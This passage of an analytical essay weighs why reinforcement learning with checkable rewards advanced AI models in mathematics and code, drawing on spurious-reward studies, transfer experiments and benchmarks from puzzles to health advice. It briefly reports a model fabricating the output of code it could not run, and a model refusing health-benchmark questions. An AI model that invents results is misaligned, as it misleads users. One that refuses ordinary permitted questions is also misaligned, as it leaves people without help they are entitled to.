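One project can fall on several rungs. A company can test the colour of a button on its website in an afternoon by showing two versions to random visitors, but it can't test a merger that way. Medicine also includes quick laboratory tests. Each row therefore describes the central question of its domain, such as whether a treatment helps patients or a strategy was wise.

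In laboratory science and short-range forecasting, it remains plausible that checkable rewards depend on how much developers invest. Robots, news archives and better filters improve the feedback, and companies have only recently begun to pay for them. In medicine, companies can pay to enroll more patients and develop better surrogate endpoints, but confirming those endpoints still takes as long as the disease takes to progress.

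The intrinsic account is strongest where a result takes years, has many possible causes and comes from conditions that will never recur. In such cases, each obstacle blocks the remedy for another. Parallel trials would reduce noise, but there is only one economy to test. A simulator would shorten the wait, but nobody can validate it without many known outcomes, and old records contain outcomes only for the choices people made. If a government starts a nursery programme in 2026 to raise children's earnings as adults, the first reward based on those earnings will arrive in the 2040s, however much a laboratory spends on training.

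## How much of the gain comes from the checkable reward at all?

The intrinsic and investment accounts give different reasons why mathematics and code had good checkers first, but both depend on the assumption that rewards from those checkers made the models better. Researchers can test this assumption by keeping the training the same but making the reward uninformative, for example by rewarding answers at random. If a model improves just as much as it did with the checker, the checker can't be the cause.

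### Training on coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on competition problems and varied only the reward rule. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Responses that earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 points |
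| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect answer | Those that matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | About half of all responses, by chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any that put something in the answer box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but this depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward carried real information.

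Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something the model already did before training, which was to write Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%.

They could also produce much of the improvement without training. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points. A related post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved the Qwen model's result by 19.4% over its default prompt. The starting score of 49.4% therefore understated what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason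 better after training should at least outperform the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

Correct rewards did more than the others. With them, the model at first used more code, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. They also had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the training text of every model in the study. The other rewards changed the score on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards had raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3.

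### Why noise can help

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, the cap that GRPO puts on each update. The cap typically lets a token's probability change by at most a fifth, so a token at 50% can move only between 40% and 60%. A token at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, so that limit never restricts it. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the cap restricts unlikely tokens more, so the model's existing habits grow stronger.

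Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs on the same model, the cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved when they removed it. They argue instead that strong models benefit from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. But by their own formulas, random rewards on average remove all the signal that correct rewards would provide, whatever the model's accuracy. A strong model loses less only because correct rewards would have given it less signal in the first place. This may explain why its scores fluctuate less during training, but it hardly explains why they rise.

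A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, from May 2025, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains in this model family to memorised answers.

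Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps that no training text could contain. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the Qwen model. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Those models may also have seen MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it used newly generated problems. The researchers took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of its main pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text, an increase of only about 0.13%. They trained both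 versions on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When those responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The extra text must have caused the difference, since nothing else about the training differed.

The best of 16 runs raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across those runs was 4.5 points. Identifying the best run requires an answer key, so the 80.0% doesn't show what a developer could achieve without one.

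Gupta and Joshi compare these explanations in their survey and consider the question open. A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the checkable reward unless the researchers also tried a meaningless reward, as DR Tulu's developers did.

The experiments in *Spurious Rewards* used models with at most 8 billion parameters and lasted 300 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. A short run gives a model little time to learn anything new, so it mostly brings out behaviors the model already had.

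### New ability or better odds?

Correct rewards could beat random ones and still teach a model nothing new, if they only made it give more often the solutions it could already find. To examine this, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success is

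$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The results for code and for questions about images were similar. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1%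 to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the untrained model limits what the trained one can do. As further evidence, they report that the untrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

One reply is that a large $k$ counts lucky guesses as successes. With only 1,000 possible AIME answers, random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems. A stricter test would count an attempt only if its reasoning was also right. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards for right answers encourage correct reasoning, even though the reasoning itself isn't checked.

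Yue and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and read the models' solutions to the hardest problems. On grade-school problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the untrained model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, after the researchers excluded one unclear case. So the untrained model was not just guessing, but a dozen AIME-level cases are too few to show how much guessing contributes across a whole benchmark. Guessing is a weaker objection in code, where a random program almost never passes every test.

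Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues report in *RLVE* (2025) that the second version of the ProRL model had trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction following. Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32, which helped slightly but did not change the outcome. They acknowledge that training on a larger scale might change it.

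The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues also counts against a strict limit. After training with correct rewards, the Qwen model's ordinary score was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. The model could already do single steps accurately before training, and it learned to chain them during training. However, 16 attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which untrained models usually pull ahead, and the Llama model did not reach this level.

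Even if training only raises the odds that a model is right on any given attempt, that improvement matters most where answers are hard to check. Someone with a proof checker can let a model try 256 times and keep a proof that works. A patient who gets 256 different diagnoses can't tell which to believe, so a model that is right on its first attempt is much more useful. Reinforcement learning could produce such a model, but it needs a checker during training.

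The comparison is hard to repeat for leading commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the versions from before reinforcement learning. Leading models now solve research problems that earlier ones could not, but both better pretraining and longer training with rewards could have contributed.

### What the training text supplies

Mathematics and code have an advantage in pretraining that has nothing to do with rewards. A great deal of both is online, and much of it follows strict conventions. Writers also explain their work. A contest solution goes through the steps, and a programmer who fixes a bug usually describes the problem and the change. A model that learns to predict such text learns what a good solution looks like before it receives any reward.

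The same institutions often produced both the pretraining text and the checkers. Art of Problem Solving has solutions next to its answers, and GitHub has explanations next to its tests. Fields without public answer keys, such as investment banking, also tend to keep their worked examples private. It is therefore hard to separate the pretraining explanation from the inherited-checkers explanation by looking at which fields advanced first.

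To separate the effect of the reward from that of earlier training, Mao and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied how much text the model had seen. The gains differed greatly. Two versions of OLMo both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems at the start, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

The versions of OLMo saved at different times showed three stages. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards brought little improvement. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. After the model began training on the selected, task-focused text, random rewards could also produce large gains. The middle stage is the best evidence that checkers matter, because the model had learned enough to use correct feedback but not enough to improve without it.

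Another experiment by Mao and colleagues shows how much a model can draw on from its earlier text. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve, so the model that improved could only have been practising how to respond to a mathematics question.

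If text matters this much, developers could improve models in fields without checkers by supplying better examples. Yue and colleagues found some support for this when they tested distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's written solutions. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the original model at every number of attempts they tested, while their reward-trained models did not. But DeepSeek had used checkable rewards to train R1. In a field where no strong model exists, people would have to write the examples.

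Pretraining explains part of the lead, but rewards still matter. In the experiments on new arithmetic problems, the model stayed the same and only the reward changed, and only correct rewards worked. Mathematics and code had both good pretraining text and a good checker, and each seems to make the other more valuable.

### Do the gains carry over to other domains?

If practice at algebra also made a model better at reading contracts, a developer could train it on algebra and get a better legal assistant without an answer key for law. Each field has so far seemed to need its own checker, but with strong enough transfer between fields, it would hardly matter whether law itself was checkable. Both main accounts would then address the wrong question about law, because improvement there would depend on whether enough checkable tasks existed somewhere to teach the skills it needs.

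Zeng and colleagues tested transfer with 400 small training environments, each of which generates its own problems and checks the answers with a program. The tasks include sorting numbers, solving sudoku puzzles and finding routes through networks. In many environments, the answer is easier for the program to check than for the model to find. For integrals, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so it already has the answer without integrating anything. In other environments, the program can run code to find the answer, while the model has to work it out by reasoning.

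Once the model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems in an environment, the program adds a harder level. The model therefore keeps getting problems that it solves only some of the time, which training with GRPO requires.

To measure transfer, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Every model did better on the test environments after training on more environments. Since one environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from the variety of problems rather than their quantity.

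They then took ProRL's second version, which had stopped improving much on its original data, and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six established benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing with the original data had added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

Almost any new material might have helped a model that had exhausted its old data, so their second comparison is more informative. They took a model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning and trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, though none of the environments was designed to resemble those tests. DeepMath-103K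 took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build.

These results support the investment account in one respect, because programs that check sorted lists and sudoku grids have long been easy to write, but somebody had to decide to train on them. Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading models build the environments, but found the quality too unreliable and built all 400 by hand.

However, the transfer was between tasks that programs can check. None of the six benchmarks involved medical advice, law or writing. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion parameters in the benchmark experiments and at most 7 billion in the others. A larger model might connect distant subjects better, or it might already have the general skills that these puzzles teach.

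Where researchers have tested more distant transfer, they have found little. Training on mathematics with correct rewards did not improve Cai and colleagues' small Llama model at school science, and training on medical exam questions hardly improved HuatuoGPT-3's medical conversations. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain likewise said that mathematical skills don't transfer as well to other work.

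The uneven gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also suggest that transfer is limited. If training in a few checkable fields improved reasoning everywhere, the gains should be more even. But the benchmarks differ in difficulty, and OpenAI doesn't publish which tasks it trained on, so the comparison can't show whether office work, for example, improved through transfer or from training on office tasks.

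## Which domains break the pattern?

Mathematics and code are easy to check and have attracted heavy investment, so either factor could explain their progress. Fields with only one of these advantages are better tests. Models should get better at puzzles that a program can score, despite little commercial demand, if checkability matters most, and at health advice, which is hard to score, if investment matters most.

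| | Funding small, recent or unknown | Heavily funded |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Interactive puzzles: 0.5% (March 2026), 62.7% (September 2026). Long office tasks completed in full: 20.6% (June 2026), 31% to 44% (November 2026) | Research-level mathematics with closed answers: about 5% (July 2025), 97.6% (September 2026) |
| **Hard to check** | Persuasion: more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers (June 2026). Open-ended theory in physics: no standing score | Health answers: 60.5% for one model and 63.4% for its successor (September 2026). Financial models: 15.8% (November 2026) |

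The columns, which show funding, are less certain than the rows. Laboratories don't publish what they spend on each field, and Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments as largely closed to outsiders. We have to infer funding from commercial value, reported purchases and what companies disclose about training.

### Puzzles that nobody needs solved

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general reasoning, released a set of small computer games with the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game program detects when the player completes a level, so scoring needs no human judgement. The basic score for a level is

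$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a good human tester needed and $a$ is the number the model took. A model that takes 100 actions where the tester took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra. These scores come from a deliberately minimal harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9%.

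Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the minimal harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the record of its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no further training. OpenAI's launch table for Astra compares its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the gain because the two scores come from different harnesses. The gain on the minimal harness is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

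It is less clear that developers had neglected these puzzles. The foundation's earlier puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, date from 2019 and are just as easy to check. The first competition offered $20,000, and the winner solved about 20%. The 2024 competition offered over $1 million and drew 1,430 teams, the best of which scored 53.5%. Language models without reasoning training still did badly in 2026. So several years of easy, exact checking had not been enough to make language models good at these puzzles.

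Scores on these puzzles rose when reasoning models arrived. The skills may have transferred from mathematics and code, or developers may have trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* presents some evidence for the second explanation. During a test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into the puzzles' colours, although the prompt didn't mention the puzzles or the colour code. That suggests the puzzles were well represented in its training data, but it doesn't show that Google used them for reinforcement learning.

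The foundation made the private test set for the newer games unlike the public examples, so that training on the examples would help less. A laboratory could still build thousands of similar games to train on. OpenAI has said its harness settings do not specifically target the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover training.

If OpenAI did not train on such games, Astra's score is good evidence against the strict investment account, because the model improved in a field where nobody had invested in improvement. It would also be evidence of wider transfer than the small-model experiments found. If OpenAI did train on them, the games resemble code, where progress needed both an easy check and a developer who chose to use it.

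### Office work, with full and partial scores

Office software is commercially valuable, but checkers for it came late. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests models on 108 long computer tasks and explains part of the delay. Companies rarely publish complete workflows, because these contain private data and depend on in-house tools, so public material is mostly tutorials and isolated problems. Trained annotators therefore had to write about 90% of the tasks. This fits the inherited-checkers explanation, since office work had no equivalent of GitHub.

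In one task, the model has to claim travel expenses through an imitation company website. It reads the policy, finds receipts in an email account, compares them with bank records and takes into account a new email that arrives while it is working. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user. At the end, programs check the files and websites against a list of checkpoints, which averages about 27 per task. A language model judges matters such as whether an email is appropriate, and these judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

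A model can pass many checkpoints without finishing the job, so the benchmark has a partial score and a stricter one that counts only tasks completed in full. The first three rows below come from the original paper, and the others come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard by Snorkel AI, which helped with the project.

| Model | Date of source | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
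| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | November 2026 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, two entries | November 2026 | 31.4% and 44.3% | 68.3% and 77.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks, so the choice of measure affects which model looks better. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* plots full completion, while OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives only a partial score, 72.6%, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

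The two entries for Opus 5 have the same effort level and tool setting but differ by 13 points in full completion. A change in the benchmark may explain the gap. Steel.dev, a company that tracks these results, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading. The leaderboard shows a clear rise since June, but its exact size is uncertain.

This case favours the investment account more than the puzzles do. Laboratories had started buying copies of office software, OpenAI reports "targeted training for professional environments" for Astra, and scores rose. The intrinsic account can still explain the higher scores, because a submitted form, like a spreadsheet total, was always either right or wrong.

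However, a task that is easy to check can still be expensive to practise. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in its best configuration, so 64 attempts at one task would cost about $4,600. Erdil and colleagues' estimate for a typical training task works out at $480 for 64 attempts, or $2,400 over five training runs. The laboratory's own cost would be lower, but each attempt would still take a long time. In the June results, none of the models in the comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, even though a program can check the result of a long task as easily as that of a short one.

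### Health advice and financial models

Health is a good test of what investment can achieve in a domain where answers are hard to check. OpenAI has invested in health features and in the physicians' criteria for HealthBench. The newer HealthBench Professional also relies on a model to grade answers, and OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers can earn more points.

On this test, Astra scored only 2.9 points more than Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, down from 60.9% for Fable 5. On AutomationBench, which covers office work, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, up from 17.4%. Part of the drop on the health test may be an artefact, because when Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5, which scored 56.4% on its own.

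Leading models seem to be improving slowly at health advice, as the intrinsic account predicts. But rubrics had already produced large gains in smaller models, such as HuatuoGPT-3's rise of more than 40 points on the original HealthBench. The leading models may have made similar gains earlier and may now be approaching the highest score the rubrics and the length adjustment allow. A score of 63% on a rubric doesn't mean 37% of the advice is wrong. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the recent training was aimed at health.

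Investment banking is a second example, because OpenAI paid more than 100 former bankers to build financial models. Snorkel AI displays results from MBABench 2.0, in which AI models build financial models in spreadsheets for 101 tasks written by experts. On 23 November 2026, Astra ranked first with 15.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding software, but it scored only 7.9% through ChatGPT.

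That is a low score for a field that has received so much attention, and it suggests that buying expert work doesn't quickly produce expert results. But there is no earlier score to show how fast models are improving. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether the bankers' spreadsheets were used to train Astra.

### Persuasion without a cheap checker

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The humans included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems remained more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was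 more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising company at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table. There is no answer key for whether a conversation was persuasive, but a researcher can ask people for their opinion before and afterwards, or count the money they give. These measurements are objective, but each one takes a person's time. All four experiments together produced less than 0.4% as many scored attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run.

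The study attributes the AI's advantage mainly to how quickly it can supply large amounts of information. With coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If this explanation is right, a developer doesn't need a persuasion checker to produce a persuasive model. Broad knowledge from pretraining and fast, fluent writing could be enough.

Neither main account easily explains this result. The model did well at persuasion without an easy check, and there is no public sign that developers spent heavily on it. But the study measured the systems' skill at one time, not how fast they had improved. Models could be highly skilled at persuasion and still be improving faster in mathematics.

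### The same field, different checks

Comparisons between fields mix up checkability with the amount of training text, the money spent and the difficulty of the work. Comparing tasks within one field removes some of these differences. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on several such tasks. The last column gives Astra's gain as a share of the points Sol missed, to allow for different starting scores.

| Field | Task | Sol | Astra | Missing points gained |
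|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Terminal-Bench 4.0: engineering tasks in a command-line window | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| Code | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 11% |
| Professional work | OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 15% |
| Professional work | OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1: computing tasks from research | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
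| Science | LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

In each pair, Astra gained more on the task that looks easier for a program to check. This pattern favours the intrinsic account, but OpenAI presents these figures without describing the graders, and the tests differ in ways that the last column can't correct for. There is also an exception within code, because Astra gained only about 5% of the missing points on DeepSWE, another software benchmark.

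For FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed Astra to write "clean, mergeable code" and described what a project's maintainers usually want, such as following existing conventions and avoiding unrelated changes. A repair can pass every test and still fall short of these standards. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs, which are hard to grade. Because OpenAI reports this instruction only for Astra, its wording may account for part of the small gain.

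Snorkel AI's November leaderboards show a similar gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 64.8% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 39.3% of Senior SWE-bench, which counts "tasteful" solutions. On SlopCode Bench, where the requirements change during the task, Sol scored 32.1% and the newer Astra 31.6%. So a model can get much better at tasks with a fixed specification without getting better at writing code that has to adapt.

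Some developers are trying to make good design testable. In LibraryDesignBench, one AI agent designs a software library, and the score depends on how well other agents can use it. A confusing design leads to failures that a grader can count. SlopCode Bench may work similarly, since a poor early decision can make a later requirement harder to meet. Both benchmarks support the investment account, because somebody had to think of a task that would expose bad design. They still measure only some of the effects of bad design, and a library that suits AI agents may be awkward for people.

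Researchers can also produce more work without producing more that experts value. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) cites a study of 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Researchers who appeared to use AI posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, while several indirect measures of quality fell. The study inferred AI use from the researchers' writing, so it doesn't prove that AI caused either change. The results fit the view that models help most with the parts of research that need the least expert judgement.

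### Closed answers and open theory

Mathematical tasks range from problems with closed answers to open conjectures. Astra nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, which has closed answers. In First Proof, reported by Nee and colleagues, experts graded four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems. At least one system produced a passing solution for seven of the ten. Astra resolved 3% of the open conjectures on which Adamczewski and Bloom tested it.

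Checkability can't explain the last drop in what looks like a steady decline as the work becomes more open-ended. Proofs of the open conjectures had to be machine-checkable, a standard at least as strict as an answer key and stricter than an expert's reading. But the conjectures were much harder, so the low score is better evidence about difficulty than about checking.

Physics separates the two more clearly. Nee and colleagues divide the checking of computational physics into four layers:

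1. Formal: whether the equations, units and code are well formed.
2. Numerical: whether the calculation settles on a stable and accurate result.
3. Physical: whether the result obeys conservation laws, behaves correctly in simple limiting cases and agrees with observation.
4. Epistemic: whether the work is new, where its evidence comes from and whether another explanation would do as well.

They judge that automation is strongest at the first layer and often useful at the second, while the other two still depend heavily on experts. Some of the third layer is also checkable, since a program can confirm that energy stays constant in a simulation. But a program can't determine from the equations alone whether a simplified model leaves out something important about a real material. That requires an experiment or a physicist's judgement about which approximations are safe.

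Nee and colleagues also measured researchers' output, which doesn't require choosing a benchmark. On a large preprint server, listings in mathematics rose by 33.5% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while listings in physics rose by 16.5%. The mathematics total was 11.9% above what Nee and colleagues would have expected from trends in other fields.

The surge is weak evidence that AI helps most where results are checkable. The number of papers doesn't show whether they are right, and Nee and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much of the increase AI caused. High-energy theory grew by 20.3% and experimental nuclear physics by only 2.6%. Theory papers are often harder to check than experimental ones but much faster to write, so some of the growth may reflect faster writing.

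### What the scores leave out

These comparisons share the bias that Wei acknowledged in popular benchmarks, which mostly test tasks that are easy to score. For example, when XLANG Lab's annotators found that a scoring program might reject good solutions, they made the check more flexible if the range of acceptable results was limited. Otherwise, they tightened the instructions or removed the task. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes the most open-ended office work from the test.

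The ARC games are even more limited. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic, that their goals are closed-ended, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Published leaderboards show the same preference. Snorkel AI displays 18 other benchmarks alongside its OSWorld results, and 17 of them report the share of tasks a model passed or solved. Some of those passes may depend on a model judge, but each task still needs a definition of success that somebody could write down beforehand.

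Models may therefore have improved at uncheckable work in ways that benchmarks don't measure. The persuasion study found such an ability only because researchers recruited thousands of people to measure it. Models may also be getting worse in ways that benchmarks don't detect. For example, rubric training made medical answers more complete but less accurate.

The bias may also affect what researchers study. Nee and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. They suggest that AI works best in fields with plenty of data and established ways to evaluate results, and so draws researchers towards them. If so, checkable fields will keep attracting effort, and it will become harder to tell whether they advance because they are checkable or because more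 people work on them.
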